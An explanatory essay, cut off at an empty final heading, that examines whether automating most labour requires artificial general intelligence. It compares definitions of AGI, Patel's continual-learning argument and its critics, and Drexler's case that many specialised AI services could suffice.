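# Does the automation of most labour depend on artificial general intelligence, and what are AI company leaders' predictions worth?

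## What "automating most labour" and "artificial general intelligence" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or beats people across nearly all cognitive work. It contrasts with specialised systems, such as chess programs, that are built or trained for a limited set of tasks. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Several companies now say they intend to build AGI. Discussions of their plans usually also include the prediction that machines will take over most human work.

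Suppose a labour ministry is deciding whether to prepare for machines to do most paid work, and its advisers conclude that AGI is fifty years off or will never come. Should the ministry still expect mass automation? The answer depends partly on facts about machines and economies, and partly on what "most labour" and "AGI" mean, because people use both terms in several ways.

### Most of what?

An occupation consists of many tasks, and a machine can take over some of them without taking over the rest. According to *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (2025), AI therefore disrupts work task by task rather than job by job, at least while it remains narrow. A share of tasks is thus different from a share of occupations, but published figures often mix the two. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, cites an estimate that GPT-4, helped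 by likely future software, could speed up more than half of the tasks of more than 46 percent of workers. This does not mean that AI can automate 46 percent of jobs, because the estimate need not include all of a worker's tasks, and a person still does the tasks that AI speeds up.

The share of tasks that machines can do can be much larger than the share of occupations they can fully automate. Suppose every occupation has ten tasks, and each task has a 90 percent chance of being automatable, independently of the others. Machines can then do 90 percent of all tasks, but only about 35 percent of occupations are fully automatable, because all ten tasks must be automatable and the chance of that is 0.9 to the tenth power. Another 39 percent of occupations have exactly one task left for a person, and the remaining 26 percent or so have two or more. In this example, "AI can do most labour" is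 true if we count tasks but false if we count whole occupations. For half of all occupations to be fully automatable, the chance for each task would have to rise to about 93 percent, and for nine in ten it would have to rise to about 99 percent.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because machines that can do 90 percent of tasks might fully automate anywhere from none to 90 percent of occupations. If all the tasks machines cannot do are concentrated in one occupation in ten, the other 90 percent of occupations are fully automatable. If instead every occupation contains exactly one task that requires something machines lack, such as remembering a client's affairs over many months, no occupation is fully automatable. I think much of the argument over whether automation needs a general learner is about which pattern real jobs follow.

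Counting hours or wages gives different totals again. Hours capture how long the remaining work takes, since the one task left over in a job may take five minutes a week or four days. Wages give more weight to expensive work. Tawil mentions that top professionals in fields like law often bill more than $1,000 an hour, and one such hour counts as much as fifty hours at $20. AI could therefore take over a large share of spending on labour but a much smaller share of the hours people work.

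A prediction about office work can come true in full without machines doing most labour, because it leaves out physical work. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd distinguishes two milestones. The first is AI that can do most economically important remote work at a skilled person's cost or less. The second, which Todd associates with human economic obsolescence, is AI that can do most economically important tasks, including robotic manipulation, more efficiently than people. Tawil describes a camp that expects AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, but even this camp thinks construction and food service workers are likely to be safe for the immediate future.

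A task is automatable if a machine could do it as well and as cheaply as a person, and automated once a machine does it in practice. Technical feasibility requires only that a machine can do the task, whatever the cost. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models firms choosing, for each task, among human labour alone, partial automation and full automation. In the model, partial automation is often the cheapest choice even where full automation is technically feasible. Machines tend to do most of the work in simple tasks with few subtasks, while people keep a larger share of more complex ones, at least where a firm deploys the system on a small or medium scale. A test showing that a model can complete a task therefore doesn't establish that replacing the person would pay, or that any firm has done it.

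Finally, "labour" may mean the work people do today or whatever work people will do later. According to Tawil, three in five of the jobs people held in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Someone in 1940 who correctly predicted which existing tasks machines would take over would still have known little about how many people would have work in 2018. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests whether AI can complete remote freelance projects, offers a reason why AI might break this pattern. The electronic calculator could do nothing except calculate, whereas the human calculators it replaced had general cognitive skills. An AI that automated all current remote work, without merely being fitted to those particular jobs, would probably have many of the same general skills, and so could take on new jobs as they appeared. Developers can in principle automate a fixed list of tasks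 without AGI by building a specialised system for each one. They cannot do so in advance for tasks that nobody has thought of yet, though they might build the systems quickly once the tasks exist.

### Three kinds of definition of AGI

Some of the confusion about AGI comes from the word "general". Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* distinguishes how many things a system can do from how well it does them: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. AI met some older definitions of AGI years ago. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts current definitions by what each counts as achieving AGI, and finds that the same system can qualify under one definition and fail under another. Three kinds of definition matter most for the question of automation: those based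 on economic output, on occupation and cost, and on cognitive ability.

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Saying that such systems exist is nearly the same as saying that AI can automate most labour. Under this definition, the claim that mass automation requires AGI is true by definition, so it is not evidence about how machines will develop.

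The charter's definition of artificial general intelligence still differs somewhat from the automation of most labour. The work that produces most of the economic value need not take up most of the hours worked, and a machine can outperform a worker without replacing that worker. The charter also refers to "systems" in the plural, so on one reading a large enough collection of specialised systems would satisfy it even if none of them were general. It would be odd to call such a collection general intelligence.

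In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that the charter's definition describes the state of the world rather than an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends in part on whether society lets AI run large medical experiments on people, so no laboratory test of the system could settle it. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that nobody can say whether a system meets an economic definition without evidence that AI is actually substituting for labour. If they are right, AGI in this sense cannot serve as an early warning of mass automation, because we would have to observe much of the automation before we could declare that AGI had arrived.

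AGI can be defined by the work it automates without any claim about employment. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from a group that evaluates AI systems, uses the term for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, including complex projects that last for months. But METR calls the effect on jobs and wages contested, because it depends on how quickly AI is adopted, on regulation and on whether demand for human labour holds up.

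Money has also depended on economic definitions of AGI. Willison (2026) recounts that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI until the companies dropped the clause in April 2026. That same month, Altman restated OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone in *Our principles* (2026), this time without defining AGI.

A definition by occupation and cost is more exact. For its panel of experts and superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets two conditions for a commercially available system. It must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, judged by the standard of 2025, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. And running it must cost no more than five times as much as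 the equivalent human labour. (The panel's median expert, assuming this comes before 2100, expects it in 2050.)

Under this definition, AGI could exist before machines had replaced many people. A system that did nine tasks out of ten in every office occupation would meet the first condition, but none of those occupations would be fully automatable. Employers also wouldn't usually pay five times a worker's cost for those nine tasks, unless the extra quality or speed was worth it. Machines could also replace very many people before AGI existed, because the system has to succeed in *every* non-physical occupation. If it failed in one, it wouldn't count as AGI, even if machines had taken over nearly all the others.

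Definitions based on cognitive ability leave the link between AGI and the automation of labour even more open. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as the standard. They draw on a psychological theory of human abilities to divide cognition into ten parts, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each part is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. They scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) at 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. They warn that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. These scores are now old (OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026), but the definition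 does not depend on them.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. It leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The missing know-how matters because, as Todd points out, employers fill most jobs with people who have specialised in them, not with randomly selected humans. An educated adult cannot work as an anaesthetist without specialist training. A system with a perfect score might learn the job, as a person might, but it would still have to be trained, paid for and permitted to do it.

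Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose something similar with a different standard of comparison. They would give the same tests, covering ten faculties, to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. They expect that a system below the human median on even one faculty would struggle in at least some real settings. They add that such tests cannot replace trials of a system in its intended workflow, which they think can help predict economic effects.

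Some people think that AGI, in a sense like this, already exists. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported. In September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither specified a definition or a test. People still do most paid work, which is compatible with all of these claims under a cognitive definition of AGI, at least for a while, but would nearly contradict them under the definition in OpenAI's charter.

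### Necessary, sufficient, or sharing a cause

If AGI is understood as an ability and mass automation as something that happens in the economy, the ministry's question has a real answer, which depends on which of several relations holds between the two.

AGI is *necessary* for mass automation if machines cannot take over most labour without it. In that case, mass automation cannot come before AGI, and a ministry convinced that AGI is fifty years away can wait to prepare for it. AGI is *sufficient* if mass automation follows once AGI exists, perhaps after a delay. Neither claim implies the other, but people who argue about whether AGI will automate everything often defend one and attack the other.

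It is also possible that the two share a cause. The same progress in models and computing power could produce both, without either depending on the other. In that case, learning that AGI will not arrive by some date would make mass automation by then less likely, but would not rule it out. As an invented example, suppose there is an even chance that AI progress stays fast. If it does, AGI and mass automation each have an 80 percent chance of arriving by that date, independently of one another; if progress slows, each has a 10 percent chance. The overall chance of mass automation is then 45 percent. If we learn that AGI will not arrive by that date, slow progress becomes the more likely explanation, and the chance of mass automation drops to about 23 percent. If AGI were necessary, it would drop to zero. *Remote Labor Index* argues that a machine able to do all remote work would probably have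 general skills. That is a reason to expect AGI and the automation of remote work to arrive close together, but it does not show that one has to come first.

There are three positions on whether automating most labour requires AGI. In the *general-learner position*, it does, or at least it requires one part of AGI, the ability to learn on the job as an employee does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Tawil summarises, thinks that without this ability AI cannot pick up the tacit knowledge that many jobs depend on. In the *specialised-systems position*, AGI is not necessary. Many bounded systems, possibly all built on the same underlying models, could together cover most of the work, so the ministry should track how many tasks machines can do rather than wait for a general machine. People who hold this view can still accept that AGI and automation share a cause.

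The *remaining-work position* holds that AGI is not sufficient to automate most labour. On this view, people would keep much of the work even after a fully general AI existed, because of cost, law, slow adoption or a preference for dealing with a person. This position is compatible with either of the other two because it answers a different question. Someone can consistently believe that only a general learner could do most jobs and that employers and customers would still give many of those jobs to people once one existed.

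## The case that mass automation needs a general learner

The best-known argument for the general-learner position grew out of podcaster Patel's (2025) disappointing attempts to use language models for production work. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with them to tidy automatic transcripts, choose clips to post and draft essays passage by passage. These tasks are short and self-contained, with text as input and output, so they should suit a language model better than almost any other office work. Patel rated the results five out of ten and continued to hire people.

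It bothered Patel most that his feedback never raised the score. A new human editor may also be mediocre in the first week, but after six months she knows what the audience likes and what her employer would cut. A language model doesn't improve this way. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, and then freeze them before customers use it. Anything a customer explains afterwards goes into the context window, the text that the model can consult while it works. This helps a lot within one session. When Patel threw out the first few paragraphs of a draft and showed the model his own, its next suggestions were good. But the model kept none of this once the session ended. It lacks continual learning, the ability to improve on the job from experience and feedback and to retain the improvement.

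### Why a set of skills is not a job

Patel explains the problem with a music lesson. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening to the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student gets one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails, so the teacher improves the notes for the next one. However good the notes become, no student learns to play, because none of them gets to practise. Patel thinks a user who keeps rewriting a model's instructions is in the same position as this teacher.

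The analogy works best for skills that people can't put into words, and playing the saxophone is an extreme case. Much of what an office worker learns, such as who approves invoices or why last year's budget has two versions, could be written in a note. Patel partly accepts this, since he expects written summaries to work better in software engineering, which is mostly text, than elsewhere. But he found them unreliable even there. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code condenses long sessions into summaries, and it often undid an optimisation that it and Patel had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

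In his second essay, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) adds an argument about the work of training AI for each new task. He recalls a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist expected AI to struggle with her work, which had recently included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model would be easy to train for it. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are valuable. A human assistant needs only an explanation and some practice, whereas someone would have to build an AI training pipeline for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task, and so on.

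This argument depends on how much of a job is peculiar to one workplace and how expensive it is to train a model for one more task. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the pipeline costs $20,000 and the task takes a technician ten minutes a day at $40 an hour. The pipeline would save about $1,700 of labour a year and take twelve years to pay for itself, by which time the laboratory would probably have changed its methods. If a thousand laboratories prepared their slides in the same way and shared the model, it would pay for itself in three working days. If AI agents could build the pipeline for $200, a single laboratory would recover the cost in about six weeks. The cost of training a model for one more task could fall quickly as AI gets better at programming.

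Patel thinks workers do a hundred such things a day, which vary by person and by day. If so, nearly every occupation includes tasks that machines can't do, and few occupations can be fully automated. He also says no predefined set of skills could automate even a single job. This is too strong, since the electronic calculator replaced human calculators without learning anything. But few jobs today are as uniform as theirs was.

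### Patel's estimates

In June 2025 Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, two Anthropic researchers who expected the automation of white-collar work within five years even in that case. Patel based his estimate on judgement rather than data on occupations. The estimate is for jobs lost, and he accepts that AI would take over many individual tasks.

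He also gave two dates at which he would accept an even bet. The first was 2028, for AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. He did not expect this sooner because a model has to work for hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and there is no large stock of recorded computer use to train it on. The second was 2032, for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. After six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

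Patel's two dates are four years apart, so he evidently thinks AI could complete a complicated week-long project before it could learn on the job as people do. Even on his view, then, some substantial pieces of office work could be automated without human-like learning.

In December he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, which is consistent with his earlier date. He defined AGI as the ability to automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs completely. Like the definition in OpenAI's charter, this makes automation part of what AGI means, so the substance of his position is the claim about learning. By 2030 he expected significant progress on learning and revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but he also expected that he would then have to name some further missing ability.

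Patel treats the AI companies' low revenue as evidence that their models lack important abilities. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the companies' revenue about four orders of magnitude lower. He doesn't think slow adoption explains the gap, because firms hire people all the time and a human-like AI would be easier to take on than a person. But revenue is a poor measure of how much work machines do. If a machine does a $40 task for 40 cents, the company that runs it earns only 40 cents, so revenue could be low even if machines were doing a good deal of the work.

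Patel's doubts are about the near term. In the long run, he thinks copies of one model could pool what each learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. A labour ministry that accepted his argument should expect modest effects at first and then very large ones across many occupations. It would probably get some warning, since he expects companies to release early, defective versions of continual learning before they have one that works as well as a person's.

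### What the laboratories' training methods imply

Patel also points to how AI companies spend their money. They rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. A supply chain of firms now builds environments in which models practise navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He sees the same problem in robotics. A person can learn to operate existing robot hardware remotely with very little training, which suggests that the hardware is adequate and that robots lack a capable learner. Without one, developers have to collect examples of laundry-folding from a thousand homes.

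One reply is that it is cheaper to teach a shared skill once, during training, than to have every copy learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says that people underestimate how many of the skills in a job are specific to one company. That may well be true, but spending on this training is still weak evidence of what a company expects. A company that expected a general learner in three years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel now, and would want the later learner to know Excel from the start, so it would buy the same training as a company that expected no such learner.

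Others reply that the companies are trying to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, so the companies must have another reason to teach that skill. Consultants will pay for it, but that too is a reason to teach it whether or not the companies expect AI to learn generally.

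Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the premise in February 2026. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that Anthropic uses these environments to get models to generalise, as happened with earlier models, rather than to cover every skill. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had specifically taught it, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with a rough linear regression.

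If Amodei is right, models that have practised in more varied environments should pick up unfamiliar tasks faster when people use them, with no further training. Seeing this happen would be much better evidence for his view than the companies' budgets. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel wrote that how far such training generalises is an open empirical question. Amodei's remark that models may get worse when they handle longer contexts than they trained on gave Patel some doubt, though he admitted that he might be reading too much into it.

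### Data efficiency and unfamiliar situations

A related argument is about data efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example. In its strongest form, the argument is that only a machine that matches people at learning from few examples and handling new situations could automate all human labour. Scientists and journalists constantly deal with things nobody has seen before, and a model that needs thousands of examples can't get them for something that happened this morning. Even driving, a fairly routine job, took much longer to automate than many developers predicted.

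Patel estimates that language models are about a million times less data-efficient than people during training. Companies can partly make up for this where a model can practise easily. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem in identical simulated computers, with a quick check of each result. They can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thinks this helps to explain why AI improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though success is easy to check in both. Developers can build imitation websites, but nobody can build an imitation of a court case, an election campaign or a new business realistic enough to learn from. The real ones take months or years, and nobody can rerun them to see which decision mattered.

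Larger models learn more from each example, so size might close some of the gap. Patel compares the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain with perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. But the usual equations for a model's error add one term that falls as the model grows to another that falls as the data grows. A larger model doesn't reduce the second term, so size can make up for only a limited shortage of data.

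However, the strong form of the argument is about *all* labour, and AI could do most labour without being able to replace a scientist. A machine may also not need to learn as efficiently as a person if it is much faster and cheaper, since it can read every relevant paper and try every known method. Mathematics used to be a standard example of work that requires new ideas, yet Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI had proved dozens of theorems by mid-2026. This is good evidence against the claim that models can only repeat what they have seen. It is weaker evidence about jobs like running a business, because a model can try and check many proofs without waiting for real-world results.

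Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI at Tesla, made a practical version of the case in October 2025. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes him as saying that an AI agent should be like an employee or intern you would hire. By that standard, Karpathy said, agents "just don't work". He said they lacked intelligence, could not use a computer well enough, handled images and other media poorly, and did not remember what people told them. He thought fixing all this would take about a decade. He had also found coding agents unhelpful on nanochat, his unusually structured project, because they kept misreading his code as the more typical code they had learned from the internet.

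### Is learning the main obstacle?

Continual learning is only one of the four weaknesses on Karpathy's list, and some of Patel's critics think others matter more. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made this case in a comment on Patel's June essay. He agreed with much of the essay, including its date of around 2032 and its doubt that AI could replace most white-collar workers without further progress. But he denied that people learn in a fundamentally different way from machines. He argued that a worker notices that something went well or badly and adjusts, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. In his view, AI does this less well because it is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree and were already shrinking.

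Greenblatt also thought that most useful tasks had a different bottleneck. In mid-2025, AI could not match software engineers given three hours to work on a problem, usually because it got confused or acted badly, not because it lacked months of experience with the project. He suspected that a modest amount of extra training would solve even Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet turned this into a convenient product. He expected AI to automate AI research completely before it learned as efficiently as the best people. If that happened, it would clearly show that a demanding occupation can be automated without human-level learning.

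Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed with Patel mainly about when AI would learn on the job as humans do. He gave a 50 percent chance that it would by the end of 2028. He reasoned that once AI could do the work of the best programmers, it would speed up AI research so much that an advance that might otherwise come in 2032 would come within the same year. His forecast is consistent with the view that mass automation needs a learner, but it implies that the learner could arrive soon.

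Nathan Lambert argued in the newsletter Interconnects that AI systems will not learn as people do and don't need to, because large amounts of context and good retrieval of past work will produce much the same result. He thinks models fail at jobs like Patel's partly because nobody gives them the relevant information. Hardly anyone has collected everything they know about their job in a form a model can read.

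Developments in programming over the following months support the critics. In February 2026, Willison (2026) again quoted Karpathy, who said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* (2026), he thought that they had crossed a threshold of coherence. He had changed his mind about coding agents within a few months, though this doesn't mean that he would now hire one as a general employee. The agents improved because models got better at carrying out long tasks, not because of continual learning. Difficulty with long tasks is the kind of weakness that Greenblatt had emphasised.

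Patel answered that programming is unusual because a codebase already serves as a written memory of the project. Amodei replied that this concedes the point, because the model reads in one session what might take a new employee six months to learn. He said customers of Claude Code rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. I think who is right depends mostly on how many other jobs could have a record as useful as a codebase. A firm might create one for insurance claims fairly easily, but it would have more trouble recording a manager's knowledge of which colleagues are reliable in a crisis.

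### Memory and learning in 2026

In 2026, models retained much more from past work than when Patel wrote his first essay, though mainly through text. Some can read around a million tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, which Amodei compares to days or weeks of human reading. Agents also keep notes and consult files from earlier projects. *Perspectives on continual learning*, which combines a survey of researchers with other people's forecasts, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball on Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Ball reported that, while planning a new project, the model would recall a problem with a dataset from an unrelated project two months earlier and allow for it. He struggled to see why this wasn't a kind of learning on the job. *When Memories Get Good* finds that newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant notes, and expects notes and long contexts to become quite useful substitutes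 for continual learning over 2026 and 2027.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* states that no frontier model can change its weights as it works. Some narrower products do learn from use. The coding tool Cursor has a model that predicts which edits programmers will accept, and it updates from more than 400 million requests a day. But it learns the same thing from everyone, whereas an employee has to learn different things from a few colleagues.

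Patel doubts that longer contexts can replace such learning, because of the memory they take up. Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token it reads, so a million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes. Six months of work could require many times that for every AI worker, though newer designs compress this information and need less memory. Patel also thinks good learning involves compression, because people get better at their jobs by remembering the few lessons that matter rather than a transcript of every day.

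Patel has become more optimistic about how AI might learn continually. In June 2025 he saw no obvious way to add this ability to existing models, but a year later he could describe several. In one of these, on-policy self-distillation, a model that has been through a long session acts as the teacher, and the same model without that experience acts as the student. Training changes the student's weights so that its predictions match the teacher's, and the lessons of the session remain after the text is gone. He suggested that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up and use this method to absorb what it had learned. But in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he still held to his main claim that AI could not do whole jobs as competently as people if it only passed notes from one session to the next.

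Cost could also limit who benefits. By Patel's rough calculation, a large model runs efficiently only when it handles more than about 2,400 streams of text at once. A big company could keep enough agents busy to justify its own continually updated copy, but a single user with a personal copy might need more than a hundred times as much computing power for the same work. If those figures hold, small employers would keep relying on people, or on notes, for some time after the technique worked.

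Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both came to expect faster progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to a little under 30. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Greenblatt's change was largely about software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, so it is better evidence for his view that other obstacles come first than for AI's ability to learn an unfamiliar job.

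Forecasts for continual learning still differ widely. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Douglas had predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, five of the seven researchers who answered the question gave less than even odds to widespread continual learners within three years. On a question closer to the general-learner position, six researchers estimated the chance that the first AI able to do the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half its wages, would be a continual learner. Four put the chance above 50 percent, so most but not all thought it likely. The survey was small, and the paper calls it low-effort.

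A continual learner also need not be general. Patel himself relays AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that future agents might be quite specialised, with a shared core of reasoning ability and the knowledge their job requires. A bookkeeping system that remembered each client's affairs for years would overcome most of Patel's objection to automated bookkeeping, even if it could do nothing else. His essays give good reasons to think that a machine must accumulate local knowledge to do most jobs, but much weaker reasons to think that one machine must be able to learn them all.

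## The case that many specialised systems are enough

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest account of how AI could take over nearly all work without any single machine that can do everything. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mainly for researchers who worried about a single, very powerful AI pursuing its own goals. He wanted to persuade them that nobody needs to build such an AI to get the benefits of advanced AI, and what he says about work is largely a by-product of that argument.

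### Services that build other services

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, such as translation or image recognition. He uses "comprehensive AI services" to mean a collection of systems that together can do nearly any task and can add a new service when somebody wants one.

People now do much of the work of building each new service, but that work is itself a set of tasks, such as working out what the client wants, proposing a design, training the system, testing it and upgrading it after complaints. None of these tasks requires a system that is good at everything. Drexler reasons that if AI can eventually do all human tasks, it can do these too, and that each one it takes over makes the next service quicker to build. In an earlier talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) mentioned a chore in AI development that a senior person at DeepMind had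 told him would require human judgement. DeepMind then published a paper in which software did it better than people.

The argument starts from the assumption that AI can come to do all human tasks, so it gives doubters no reason to believe that. It does show that someone can accept the assumption without expecting a single general machine. Drexler also thought that fundamental new ideas in AI would depend on people for some time.

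Drexler answers the complaint that AI doesn't learn on the job by distinguishing learning from performance. We call children intelligent when they learn quickly, but we also call an expert intelligent for doing difficult things well. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems in her field. AI developers routinely separate learning from performance, and the learning can happen centrally. A self-driving car company can collect millions of miles of experience a day, train on all of it, and send the improved software to every car. This works less well for Patel's video editor, who has to learn one employer's taste.

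Drexler's other main argument is that specialisation is efficient. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and customer-service staff, and they train separately because little of what one group knows is useful to another. Somebody has to coordinate them, but the coordinator doesn't need to know most of what they know. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a floor and each service as a tile covering part of it. When a request falls into a gap between tiles, a slower service that uses more resources trains a new system to fill it. The first use requires data and computing power for this training, but later uses need little of either.

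AI has since become more general than Drexler's account suggested. In his 2018 talk he doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything, because he could not see what single reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. Models trained to predict the next word of a text have learned a good deal of both chemistry and Greek, though not how to control such robots. Developers now often make a specialised product by adapting a general language model. This is compatible with the specialised-systems position, but it makes a single system that does most things seem more plausible than it did in 2019.

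### Where Ngo agreed and where he didn't

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler over several months. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he was broadly sympathetic to the claim that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed. He suggested that a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as a lawyer does. If the same happened in most professions, society would change enormously while AI still couldn't reason in general ways.

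By AGI, Ngo meant one system that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as any human, which is much harder than matching a well-educated adult. Mass automation can more easily come before AGI when AGI is defined this strictly.

Ngo objected that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments on Drexler's ideas, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and hand the result to another that did the writing. He accepted that an AI might have separate parts inside it, but argued that people are bad at deciding what the parts should be, and that systems which learn their own internal organisation had already been beating systems that people had divided up by hand.

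People also use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a hundred services all need to read, plan and remember, it may be cheaper to build one system that does these things, particularly if it can pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. Whatever combines the services to handle an unfamiliar request would also need a broad understanding of the world, so it might need some of the generality that Drexler hoped to do without.

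These are good reasons to expect general systems to replace specialised ones eventually, but weaker reasons to think that automating most work requires a general system. A general system might be the cheaper way to automate an office, but the office's owner will buy a set of specialised ones if they are already cheaper than the staff. The objection that some tasks can't be divided is more serious, because it applies to much professional work. But one service can do the whole of an indivisible task if somebody can train it to. A service that drafts an entire legal brief, for example, is still specialised if it can't do anything else.

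### The claim that current methods would do

Patel's estimate of job losses was a response to the Anthropic researchers Bricken and Douglas. In an interview that Patel (2025) published in May of that year, they made a much bolder claim than Ngo's. Bricken said that even if AI progress stalled completely and models remained uneven and without general intelligence, he would still expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years, because collecting data on each job would be easy enough and so valuable. He said this would hold "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed, saying he thought existing algorithms were sufficient, given enough data of the right kinds, and that the cost was trivial compared with the salaries.

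Neither of them expected progress to stall. Earlier in the interview, Douglas had said that a "drop-in white collar worker", which would be something like a general learner, was very likely within two years and close to certain within five. The claim about a stall is a fallback argument that white-collar work would be automated even if that forecast were wrong, and someone could accept either claim without the other.

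When Patel asked what collecting the data would involve, Douglas imagined training a model on recordings of every screen in America, so that it learned what office work looks like. The model would then practise long tasks by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on results that are easy to judge, such as whether a website works, whether it goes down and whether people like it. The recordings matter because a model that never succeeds at a task gets no reward to learn from.

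Douglas's own account of where models do well suggests a limit. He said they were good at work for which someone could supply a good feedback loop, and gave programming as the main example, because code either passes its tests or fails them. He thought an AI was more likely to do Nobel-winning science than to write a Pulitzer-winning novel, because more of the steps in science can be checked. He also warned that a user's thumbs up can be a terrible reward signal. Much office work is, like a novel, hard to check. Nobody can run a test on a performance review or a letter to an unhappy client, and the client's eventual reaction may depend on many other things.

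Bricken and Douglas gave no estimate of how many tasks there are or what each would cost to teach. Douglas observed that AI companies were spending far more on computing power than on people to produce training material. Otherwise, he said, the revenue of Scale AI, a large supplier of such material, would be something like $10 billion. So by mid-2025 nobody had tried to collect data job by job on the scale that the claim requires. Companies may have found that another dollar of computing power improved their models more. But the claim was then an estimate by two employees of a company that sells AI, and neither it nor Patel's much lower estimate had been tested.

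### Building practice environments for each job

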